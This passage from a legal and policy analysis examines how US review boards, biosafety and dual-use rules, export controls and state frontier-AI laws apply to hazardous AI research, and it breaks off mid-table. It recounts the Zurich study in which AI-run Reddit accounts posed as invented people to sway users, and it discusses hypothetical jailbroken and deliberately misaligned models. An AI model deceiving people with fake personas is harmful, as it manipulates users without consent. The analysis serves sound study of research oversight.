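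The dispute grew in April 2021, when members of the same group sent the kernel developers poor-quality patches from another project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, thought they were a second round of the experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The computer science department suspended the research on April 21, the day its leaders learned the details, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, sent the university a list of demands. One was that future board reviews ensure that people consent to experiments on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

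The researchers apologized in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), explaining that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the flawed patches. They also withdrew the paper. In a letter reproduced by The Cyber Post, they wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study.

Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, had led review boards for 20 years. In *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (Times Higher Education, 2021), he said that applying review board procedures to computer science experiments was misguided, and that the department should have provided the oversight. He agreed that the researchers should have asked Linux for permission. Kroah-Hartman was not satisfied with the board's finding. He said he had been "researched on" and did not like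 learning about it afterwards.

The program committee reviewed the board's documents and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail. Its members never agreed on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they agreed that the study broke the principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 adaptation of the Belmont Report for computing research. They also agreed that a test on a simulated software project would have been as useful and much less risky. The conference set up its own ethics committee, which could reject a paper even if a review board had approved the research.

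The board's finding is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule. The researchers exchanged messages with the maintainers, which is interaction, and recorded how they responded. Whether a particular maintainer catches a planted flaw is surely information about that person's performance, even if the paper's topic is the patching process. A board that looked only at the topic and had few details of the experiment could easily have missed this. By the time it ruled, the maintainers had already done the reviewing without pay. Linux users, whom a successful flaw might have harmed, were not subjects under any reading of the rule.

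### The University of Zurich and the Reddit comments

The Zurich researchers consulted an ethics committee before experimenting on r/changemyview, a forum on the social media site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They ran AI-controlled accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the researchers measured success by counting the "deltas" that users award to an argument that shifts their view.

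Some accounts had invented life stories, including one that posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also had a model read users' old posts and guess their age, ethnicity, location and politics. They falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent, according to the instructions published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

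The committee at the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plans in 2024. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the Washington Post that the application covered a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, and that one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. Its advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not heed it.

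The forum's moderators revealed the experiment to users in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. The university refused at first. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also quotes the researchers' defense that they had read every comment before posting it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

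Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company would send formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

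As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI's test of its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, although such a test would not show how real users respond to a reply. The researchers could also have asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help with studies if approached first. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, told Horizons that research in a community needs the consent of whoever has authority there. She would also have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether another method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge gained justified the lack of consent. Afterwards, she said, researchers should explain the study and let people remove their data.

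None of the committee's published advice was about the models. A US board reviewing the same plan under the Common Rule could have made following its advice a condition of approval, but it would probably have raised much the same points.

### Decisions on Cases C and E

In Case C, the trial with 40 students and the jailbroken model, the students are human subjects because the researchers interact with them directly and study how well they perform.

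The project might still be exempt. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, provided that the researchers record the answers anonymously or that disclosing them would not harm the person. A written quiz about household chemistry could qualify. But a benign intervention must be brief and harmless, and a board is unlikely to consider a model harmless if it may produce graphic threats or instructions for a weapon. Case C needs board approval if its tasks are realistic enough to measure danger.

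In Case E, the undisclosed AI agent replies to people on a live forum on behalf of the researchers, who collect what those people write back. This is interaction, so it doesn't matter that the posts are public. The responses also show what the users think and how they react, even if the researchers are only interested in the agent.

Case E therefore has human subjects too, and it cannot use the exemption for benign interventions because nobody agreed in advance to take part. The board could waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the users' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the board should also have the researchers explain the study to users afterwards. A study whose agent posts harmless film recommendations might meet those conditions, but one whose agent claims to be a rape survivor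 probably would not.

The board would have plenty to ask about both projects:

| | Case C: students use the jailbroken model | Case E: an agent posts on a live forum |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Do students know that the model may not refuse harmful requests? Can they leave without losing pay or course credit? | Why can't the researchers ask users first? Have the moderators agreed? |
| Deception | Does the group hide the purpose of the tasks, and when will it explain? | Does the agent pretend to be human? When will users find out, and can they withdraw their data? |
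| Harmful content | What might students see, and who will help if it distresses them? Could they injure themselves by following the model's advice? | Could the agent abuse or mislead a vulnerable user? Does a person check each post, and who can shut the agent off? |
| Data | Who can read the chat logs, and could a student's requests cause trouble if they leaked? | Does the group store usernames or profile people? Could a reader trace a quoted post to its writer? |

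The board would normally not ask where the group keeps the weights, who can copy them, whether the group will delete them when the study ends, or whether it plans to put the jailbroken model online. It would have a reason to ask if the answer affected the subjects, for example if the group fine-tuned the model on the students' conversations and the released weights might reveal those conversations. Otherwise these questions concern people outside the study, and under the rule's long-range effects clause, boards should not consider the possible consequences of applying a study's findings.

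The board could require the group in Case C to filter the model's answers before students see them, which would leave the model's original weights unchanged. If the board rejected the study, the group could not recruit the students, but the Common Rule would not stop the group from keeping the model, testing it with software and publishing the weights.

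## What harms a board may weigh once it reviews a project

To approve Case C, the trial with 40 students and a jailbroken model, the board needs more than the students' consent. It must also find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks to the students, chosen them fairly and protected their privacy. For a hazardous model, the most important requirement is 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), under which the board compares the study's risks with its benefits.

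### The approval test

eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* gives the test in the Justice Department's copy of the Common Rule. Risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to any benefits the subjects can expect and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The board should count only risks and benefits that result from the research. If patients would receive a drug whether or not they joined the study, its side effects are not a risk of the study.

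The students in Case C get almost nothing from the trial except their pay. *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects*, which considers experiments that expose healthy volunteers to pesticides, reports that most agencies and commentators do not count payment as a benefit. If volunteers gain nothing else, the experiment's benefits depend on the value of the knowledge to society. The board in Case C would therefore have to decide whether learning how much the model helps novices is worth the risk that a student sees something distressing, gets hurt following bad advice or has an embarrassing chat log leaked.

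The knowledge a study produces need not be very important if the risks are small. The national commission that wrote the Belmont Report advised that a review board should not stop a study for seeming scientifically marginal if it poses no significant risk to its subjects (Federal Register, 1978). In its final rules, HHS (1981) also dropped a proposal that boards judge whether a study's methods suit its objectives, and left that judgment to peer review.

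### Where the long-range effects clause came from

The same paragraph of the regulation ends with the long-range effects clause, under which boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for. Its only example is a study's possible effects on public policy. Elisa Hurley, who led the research ethics association PRIM&R, pointed out in its *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* that the FDA's rules contain the same clause.

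The government had taken a related position on welfare experiments in 1976. Such an experiment might require some recipients to work for their benefits, report their income more often or pay part of their medical costs. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Secretary's Interpretation of “Subject at Risk”* stated that these burdens did not put anyone "at risk" within the meaning of the regulations. The department had never intended the regulations to protect people from the effects of research aimed at social or economic change. This position went further than the later clause, because the people who might lose money were the experiment's own subjects.

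The clause comes almost word for word from the commission's 1978 report. In remarks that the regulation omits, the commission added that long-range consequences might be relevant to an institution's own decision about whether to allow the research, and that the board could advise the institution's authorities in such cases. The commission therefore expected someone at the university to be able to consider these harms, even though the board could not count them as research risks.

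About 500 people and organizations commented on the rule before HHS adopted it. A few found the clause on long-range effects unclear and wanted to delete it, while a few others agreed that boards should leave those effects out. HHS kept the clause, explaining that boards should consider the risks and benefits of conducting the research, not its possible long-range effects on public policy.

The usual reason for the clause is that without it, a board might block a study because its members disliked the policies it could lead to. A commenter on PRIM&R's blog, recalling a meeting, wrote that some board staff would regard research that could support gun control as harmful. A board has no obvious way to settle such disagreements.

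There is tentative evidence that boards have done this. In 1985, the psychologist Stephen Ceci and colleagues found that boards blocked politically sensitive studies more often than comparable studies on less sensitive subjects, according to Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*. The finding appeared four years after HHS adopted the clause, so the clause may not have been very effective.

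An agency with its own review committee can have a more direct interest in a study's results. In Massachusetts, a state health department committee helps review studies that use confidential data from the cancer registry, and whose findings could pressure the department to act. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* cites the clause to argue that the committee's role in such reviews should be limited.

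These are good reasons to stop boards from judging a study by its likely conclusions, but they apply much less to whether a laboratory keeps something dangerous on its server.

### Benefits to society count, but harms to society do not

Under the approval test, a board can count benefits to society as part of the "importance of the knowledge", but it can count only harms to subjects. SACHRP criticized this asymmetry in its 2022 advice on AI and found it in the consent rules too. Researchers must tell subjects about benefits to them "or to others", but only about foreseeable risks to the subjects themselves.

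SACHRP thought AI research benefited from the asymmetry because the most important harms of that research fall on groups. It was mainly concerned with profiling and algorithms that reinforce existing bias, rather than stolen model weights. It expected most boards to read the clause as barring them from protecting groups against even those harms.

In Case C, the researchers might tell the board that their results will help protect the public by helping AI companies decide which requests to block. The board can count that benefit in the study's favor. The results might also show that the model helps novices most with one particular step in making a poison, so a criminal who read the paper would know what to ask. The board should not count that danger against the study, even though it comes from the same finding as the benefit.

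The board can still do a lot for the 40 students. Besides requiring filters and support, it can have the researchers remove the most dangerous tasks and improve the consent form. The commission wanted researchers to tell subjects anything they would probably want to know, even if it was not on the standard list. A student might well want to know that the results could help someone make a weapon, and might decline to take part because of it. Telling students this would respect their choice, but the trial would still go ahead if enough others signed up.

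A board worried about people outside the study could also follow the commission's 1978 advice and write to the university's vice-president for research. University officials can still block an approved study, and the clause does not prevent the board from telling them why they might want to, as long as the board does not base its own decision on those reasons.

### Whether a stolen model is a long-range effect

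Suppose someone copies the jailbroken model from the researchers' server during the trial and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. The regulation does not make clear whether this harm is a long-range effect of applying the study's knowledge or a direct risk of running the study.

On a broad reading of the clause, the harm a thief does with the model is a long-range effect, because the researchers made the model to learn something and the thief is using the result. The harm also depends on the decisions of someone with no connection to the university. This reading is close to usual practice. Bernstein and colleagues report that most university boards interpret the Common Rule as leaving out harm to society. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on giving institutions the power to veto AI projects, describes boards as having no authority over harm to third parties or over dual-use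 research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

On a narrow reading, the clause covers only what people do with a study's findings. The researchers had the model's weights before the first student arrived, so the weights are not knowledge gained from the trial. A theft of the weights in the trial's second week is hardly "long-range" either. The clause's history supports this reading to some extent, since both the commission and HHS distinguished the conduct of research from its effects on public policy. Keeping a jailbroken model on a server that 40 students can use is part of conducting the research.

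The two readings give different answers for some of the things that could go wrong in Case C:

| Event | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal learns from the published paper which tasks the model helps with | Long-range effect | Long-range effect |
| The researchers publish the weights with the paper, and a stranger misuses them | Long-range effect | Unclear, because the weights are not findings but the harm comes after the study |
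| A thief copies the weights from the server during the trial | Long-range effect | Direct risk |
| A student follows the model's advice during a session and injures a passerby | Direct risk | Direct risk |

The narrow reading fits the words better. If a virus escaped from a vaccine trial, few people would describe the infections as an effect of applying knowledge.

But the narrow reading alone does not let the board count harm to the hospital's patients. The approval test covers risks to subjects, and those patients are not subjects. Even without the clause, a board that followed the test literally would have no reason to count harm to them.

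The board might also have to separate the risk of the trial from the risk of the model. The regulation excludes the risks of treatment that subjects would receive anyway. By analogy, if the researchers in Case A had already built the model and would keep it regardless of the trial, the trial adds only the danger of letting 40 more people use it. The researchers could reduce that danger by hosting the model on a website they control instead of giving students the weights.

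### Harm to people who are not subjects

Research can injure people who never took part in it. From 1975, the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) uses this history to argue that researchers have duties to "non-subjects", people whom research may affect but who do not meet the definition of a human subject.

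SACHRP acknowledged that the approval criteria do not mention harm to people who are not research subjects, but pointed out that the regulations do not specifically forbid boards to consider it and that many boards already do. It recommended that boards identify risks to non-subjects that are more than minimal and try to reduce them. Its examples include a family member who could catch an infection from a volunteer, and a caregiver whose dementia patient might become aggressive when researchers change the patient's treatment.

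SACHRP kept the long-range effects clause as a limit on this duty. Boards should consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly it results from the research, which SACHRP called "causal proximity". For example, publishing the results of a study of a cluster of teenage suicides could directly harm the families by revealing who they are and adding to the stigma they face. If an insurer then refused to cover them, that harm would be too remote for the board to consider. SACHRP took the same view of any harm that depends on a chain of events, even a foreseeable one.

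The case of a student who injures a passerby by following the model's advice is fairly similar to the dementia patient's, because in both the study changes what a subject does and someone nearby gets hurt. The attack on the hospital looks more like the insurer's refusal, because the thief has to get into the server, decide to attack a hospital and succeed. A board could argue that the leak is a direct result of careless storage, and that a hospital attack is serious enough to consider even if it is unlikely. SACHRP gave no examples involving theft and did not explain how to weigh a remote but catastrophic harm. Based on SACHRP's discussion of causal proximity, though, the hospital attack probably falls outside the board's responsibility.

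SACHRP would also let a board rely on a more specialized committee, much as boards rely on radiation safety committees when a study uses radioactive material. In Case C, that would help only if the university had a committee that understood the security of AI models.

The Common Rule does mention people other than subjects in its reporting requirements. 45 CFR 46.108(a)(4) requires written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the board, university officials, the agency concerned and OHRP or its equivalent. If someone stole the model during Case C, the researchers should report the theft because it could endanger others. A planned release of the weights would be harder to describe as unanticipated.

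SACHRP accepted that a duty to report a problem does not include a duty to prevent it. A report also does not necessarily give the board grounds to suspend its approval, since a theft that harms only strangers might involve neither a breach of the board's conditions nor serious harm to subjects. The board would have stronger grounds if it had made secure storage a condition of approval, which it could justify if the server also held the students' chat logs.

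Neither the reporting duty nor SACHRP's recommendation gives a board authority over a project that has no human subjects. The reporting procedures apply to research that the Common Rule covers, and SACHRP was advising boards on human-subjects studies. SACHRP recognized that research outside the boards' jurisdiction could still harm groups of people, but it left that problem to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors, among others. If the thief stole the same model in Case A, where only software tests it, the Common Rule would not require anyone to tell the board.

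### Whether harm reduces the importance of the knowledge

The reader who described the gun control discussion on PRIM&R's blog also thought that boards could already consider harm to society. A board has to assess the importance of the knowledge a study will produce, and the reader thought this importance could be negative. Many board members would hesitate to approve a study so weak that it would probably mislead people. The reader argued that they should also consider whether a study would foreseeably cause people to lose benefits, go to prison or suffer discrimination. In Case C, a board could apply the same argument to results that would mainly help poisoners.

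Hurley read the regulation as explicitly counting the promise of knowledge as a benefit and excluding careless or unscrupulous uses of AI tools from the risks. She suggested that it might be time to revisit this rule. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, likewise raise the rule as an objection to boards' considering biased uses of medical AI, and they are sympathetic to the view that it restricts boards unnecessarily. Critics would have less reason to object to the rule if they thought boards could easily avoid it.

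The reader's interpretation would leave the clause with almost no effect, because a board could subtract from the benefits every harm that it must leave out of the risks. It would also let members reject a study because they disliked its likely influence on gun laws, which is the kind of decision the clause is supposed to prevent. The wording does give the reader some support, since the clause covers what a board may count as a research risk and does not mention the importance of knowledge. It also uses "should", while the approval test uses "shall".

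A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. If the researchers in Case C say that their results will help AI companies improve their safeguards, the board can ask how the results will reach those companies. If the researchers have no plan to share them, the board can give that benefit less weight. This requires the board only to check a claim in the application, not to estimate what criminals might do.

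Even so, this would rarely be enough to reject Case C. If the tasks are safe, the answers are filtered and the chat logs are secure, the students face little risk, and even a modest benefit would justify the study.

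## Other reviews a university laboratory might face in the United States

A not-human-subjects determination means only that the Common Rule does not apply. A group that plans to build the jailbroken model in Case A or the deliberately misaligned model in Case B might still need permission from someone else. Universities run other mandatory reviews, most of which depend on what the researchers physically handle. For instance, a group that experiments on live vertebrates needs approval from an animal care committee.

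Biosafety and biosecurity rules, export controls and new state AI laws are worth checking if a model is hazardous. Biology reviews are the closest precedent for reviewing such a model, because they consider harm to the public and, in some cases, how other people could misuse the results. Cases A and B probably don't need approval under any of these rules before work begins, but sending either model abroad could require an export license.

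### Institutional biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee reviews laboratory work with hazards such as genetically modified viruses. It follows guidelines that NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on "biohazards". The policy would cover biomedical laboratory research that may endanger human health and uses disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can spread).

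The comment period closed on October 19. Harvard Medical School, which keeps a public list of regulatory changes, still described the draft as under consideration in mid-November, so the older guidelines remain in force for now.

Under the draft, a committee would have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution who represent the surrounding community. Researchers could not start covered work until the committee or its delegate approved it, and they would need a new approval at least every three years. The committee would decide how much physical containment the work needs. It would also have to tell NIH within 24 hours about serious incidents, such as an infection caught in the laboratory. If a university broke the rules, NIH could add conditions to its funding or end it.

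NIH calls biosafety committees, review boards and animal care committees the three pillars of oversight in biomedical research. A biosafety committee can consider a wider range of harm than a review board. It assesses risks to staff, public health and the environment, so it has to account for a virus that might infect people living nearby, even if the study has no human subjects.

The draft would also apply to more projects, because a university that received any NIH money would have to follow the policy in all its covered research, whoever paid for it. OHRP has moved in the opposite direction by removing the option for universities to extend their federal assurance to privately funded studies.

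Cases A and B do not trigger this review under either the draft or the older guidelines on genetic material. Model weights are not a microbe or a toxin, and the draft defines laboratory research as work in biological containment facilities, which do not include server rooms. This holds even if the jailbroken model gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen. The draft would let a university give its committee extra responsibilities, which could presumably include reviewing AI models, but NIH would not require that.

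### The 2024 policy on dual-use research

A laboratory could contain a virus perfectly and still publish instructions for making it. The federal government has tried to address this danger through its policies on dual-use research.

The U.S. government's *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, issued in May 2024, required universities to review certain federally funded experiments on listed pathogens and toxins if someone could easily misuse the results. Universities also had to review federally funded work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Each university needed a review entity to assess the risks and benefits and help the researchers write a plan for reducing the risks. The funding agency could suspend or end its support if a researcher or university did not follow the process.

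These requirements did not cover research done entirely on computers, but the policy included voluntary guidance encouraging universities to review computational models, including AI, that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. The guidance applied regardless of who funded the work.

The U.S. government's *US DURC PEPP Implementation Guidance* illustrated such a review with the example of a tool that predicts which genetic changes would help a dangerous pathogen spread or evade immunity. The researchers would consider how someone could misuse the tool, then decide whether to publish all, some or none of the results. The guidance also advised them to talk to the university's security and information technology offices about protecting the work.

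This is close to the review a hazardous model would need, since it considers the model itself, its possible misuse and whether to release it. At least one institution wrote it into its own rules. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), which took effect in January 2025, includes procedures for identifying purely computational projects that the federal requirements did not cover. A jailbroken chatbot like the one in Case A would still have fit poorly, because the guidance was about tools for designing biological agents.

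### What the July 2026 policy requires

On July 20, 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research with a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and if the research could cause significant negative consequences for society.

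Research that could *potentially* meet this definition can still receive federal money, but only after review. The process has several steps:

1. Before applying for funding, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. The university also attests that the researcher got it right.
2. If the project may meet either definition, the researcher and the university's institutional review entity prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest.
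3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A single review body for the whole government studies these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. The agency makes the final decision.

The plan in the third step must change the experiments so that the researchers do not carry out dangerous gain-of-function research at all, even with safety measures. If they later realize that their work may meet the definition, they must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

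For a violation, an agency can revoke a university's current funding and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years, and it may treat one researcher's violation as the university's. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over false statements made to obtain money. The outside body can audit up to a quarter of researchers' negative attestations each year.

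These reviewers can also consider harm that comes from the spread of knowledge, which a review board is supposed to leave out. The policy's definition of negative consequences includes this harm as an "information hazard". In Case C, a reviewer of potential gain-of-function research should count the danger that a criminal might learn from the published paper, even though a review board should not.

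Parts of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research are still unclear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. CITI Program notes that one part of the policy requires a review entity only at universities with potential gain-of-function research, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* says the outside review body belongs to the sponsor, but the policy provides for one body shared by all agencies.

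Guidance from the agencies might settle such questions. It was due within 120 days, by November 17, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. Harvard Medical School's list, which runs to November 16, includes no NIH guidance on the policy. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged as potential gain-of-function research must stay paused until the agency's own requirements are in place.

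### Purely computational research and entities of concern

The July policy replaced the voluntary guidance on computational models with a short passage. It does not ban purely computational work, such as using software to design a new virus, as long as no "entity of concern" takes part. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes this as an alternative to banning funding for biological research that uses AI.

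The exception covers life sciences research conducted in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Federal officials are supposed to publish lists of these entities where appropriate. If a US group's partner at a listed foreign institution trained part of a protein design model, the project could not receive federal money, even if the model only designed harmless enzymes. A citizen of that institution's country working in the US laboratory would not trigger the exception merely by being there, because the definition covers research conducted abroad.

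Cases A and B fall outside the policy for two reasons. Studying a general chatbot that no longer refuses requests, or one that conceals a bad goal, is not life sciences research in any ordinary sense. Neither group works with a biological agent, which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either that can cause harm, along with biological toxins. If the group in Case A tests the model with questions about viruses, an official might call the project life sciences research, but it still could not be dangerous gain-of-function research without a biological agent.

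### A worked example: the biological design model

Suppose that a US university with federal life sciences funding trains a model on genetic sequences so that it can propose new viral proteins. The researchers use public data that has no connection to identifiable people, and they have no foreign partners. Later they decide to make a virus that carries one of the model's designs, and they apply for a federal grant to do it. The requirements change as the project moves from the computer to the laboratory:

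| Stage | July 2026 policy | Biosafety committee |
|---|---|---|
| The group trains the model | Any federal grant application includes a written attestation, but the work is not gain-of-function research | No review |
| The model produces designs, which stay on the computer | Still purely computational | No review |
| The group proposes to make the virus, which might spread more easily | The policy's review process begins | The group must plan for approval before laboratory work |
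| The group receives funding and starts work | The university's review entity checks the plan at least once a year | The committee oversees containment |

The policy applies at the third stage, when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that would meet one of its definitions, so the review begins before anyone has made the agent. Designing the agent computationally does not exempt it. Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that the requirements could cover any biological agent, not only listed pathogens, which matters for designs not found in nature.

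If the group instead proposed to make a harmless enzyme, the researcher would still attest that the project did not meet the definition, but that review would end there. The biosafety committee might still have to approve the work if it involved genetically modified cells. Under NIH's draft, a novel agent with no established containment level would also need a decision from NIH. The draft's examples of novel agents include organisms made with the help of AI.

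The group would face another check when it ordered DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of November 5, 2026, that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which verify both the customer and the sequence. According to Harvard Medical School, this becomes mandatory for purchases with NIH funding on July 13, 2027, and older screening requirements apply until then. The new policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on whoever developed the design model.

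One can reasonably argue that review should start at the laboratory stage. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. Many designs will fail, and reviewing all of them would take a lot of experts' time. But the service also reports a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools cannot detect. If that happened, the later checks would be less effective than they appear.

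The bigger problem is that the group can release the model outside the university before the third stage. If it put the weights online after training, a stranger could use them to design a pathogen and make it in a private laboratory. The July policy would not require anyone to review that release. The voluntary 2024 guidance encouraged researchers to consider the danger of such a release.

Private laboratories also face fewer rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) says that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research beyond the Federal Select Agent Program. The Service identifies that program as the only federal biosafety law with enforceable legal penalties. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain agents and toxins, and a model that describes one of them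 is not itself a controlled material.

### Export controls

Export controls are more likely than biosafety rules to apply to a model, because they cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR parts 730–774) govern most civilian and dual-use items, and the State Department's rules (22 CFR parts 120–130) govern military ones. The July policy left both sets in force.

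Export controls apply to transfers, so researchers do not need a license merely to build a model on their own server. Emailing a file to someone abroad is an export, and showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as one. Whether the sender needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The government can refuse a license and punish violations.

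Two exclusions exempt much university research from the Commerce Department's export rules. The first, 15 CFR 734.7, generally covers technology or software that is already available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. The second, 15 CFR 734.8, covers technology or software that comes from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The State Department has similar but narrower exclusions.

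In Case A, the open-weight model that the group downloaded is already public. If the group intends to publish its altered version too, the fundamental research exclusion would probably cover that version. If the group plans to publish a paper but keep the weights private because they are dangerous, the exclusion may not cover the weights. The university's export control office should then look at the project before anyone sends a copy to a colleague in another country. The office might well conclude that no license is necessary, since the weights can be subject to the rules without needing one. Case B raises the same question.

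This is awkward for safety, because a group that releases a jailbroken model to everyone may have less to worry about under these rules than one that shares it privately with a single foreign colleague. The exclusions were designed to protect open science, not for deciding whether publishing something is wise.

If a company lends a laboratory unreleased weights under a confidentiality agreement, studying them does not make them a product of fundamental research. A contract that lets a sponsor block publication can also remove the fundamental research exclusion from the laboratory's results.

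Universities that receive more than $50 million in federal research money must also have research security programs, which cover cybersecurity, insider threats and export control training. The group in Case A might learn from such a program how to protect its server, but these programs do not include a review of whether the group should build the model.

### State laws on frontier AI

Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI development, according to the Congressional Research Service's November 2026 overview. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. Illinois was the third state to do so, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes its law as the first to require independent safety audits. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many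 of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, report that New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it into line with California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law closely follows both. All three laws place requirements on developers, such as publishing their safety practices and reporting serious incidents. None of them sets up a committee to approve individual research projects.

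These duties depend on the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties in the Illinois law apply to large frontier developers.

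A typical academic project is far below the first threshold. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10^18 operations. The threshold is roughly 24 million times higher.

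According to KPMG's summary, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The group in Case A would not meet this definition even if it started with an open-weight model that passed the threshold, because another company did the original training. The group in Case B would not meet it either unless it trained an enormous model from scratch.

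Many large research universities, especially those with hospitals, take in well over the $500 million annual revenue threshold. They avoid the strictest duties only because they do not train models at the scale that triggers them.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (August 2026) compares the three laws and shows that only New York's explicitly exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The New York law also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium that includes universities in the state. A university in California or Illinois that trained a model above the threshold could not rely on such an exemption and would need to check its duties under state law.

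A federal law might change little for university laboratories. UIDP, which works on partnerships between universities and companies, describes a proposal called GAAIA that would require independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The proposal could still affect universities through their purchasing and their research agreements with those companies.

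## How other countries set the limits of ethics review

An ethics committee can act on a hazardous model only if it reviews the project and is allowed to consider the harm. In the US, the human-subjects requirement narrows which projects review boards see, and the long-range effects clause narrows which harms they may consider.

Canada requires committees that review biomedical studies to consider the effects on society, but its national ethics policy covers research involving humans. If a Toronto laboratory built the jailbroken model in Case A, it would have no participants, so the policy would not require a committee to review the project. China and the European Union both have procedures that could cover Case A.

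### Which harms committees may consider

*International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules in 22 countries. Scholars of law and research ethics from each country answered a standard set of questions, including whether the rules require, allow or forbid committees to consider the "societal implications" of a biomedical study, such as its effects on the economy, health equity and public health.

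| Rule on societal implications | Countries |
|---|---|
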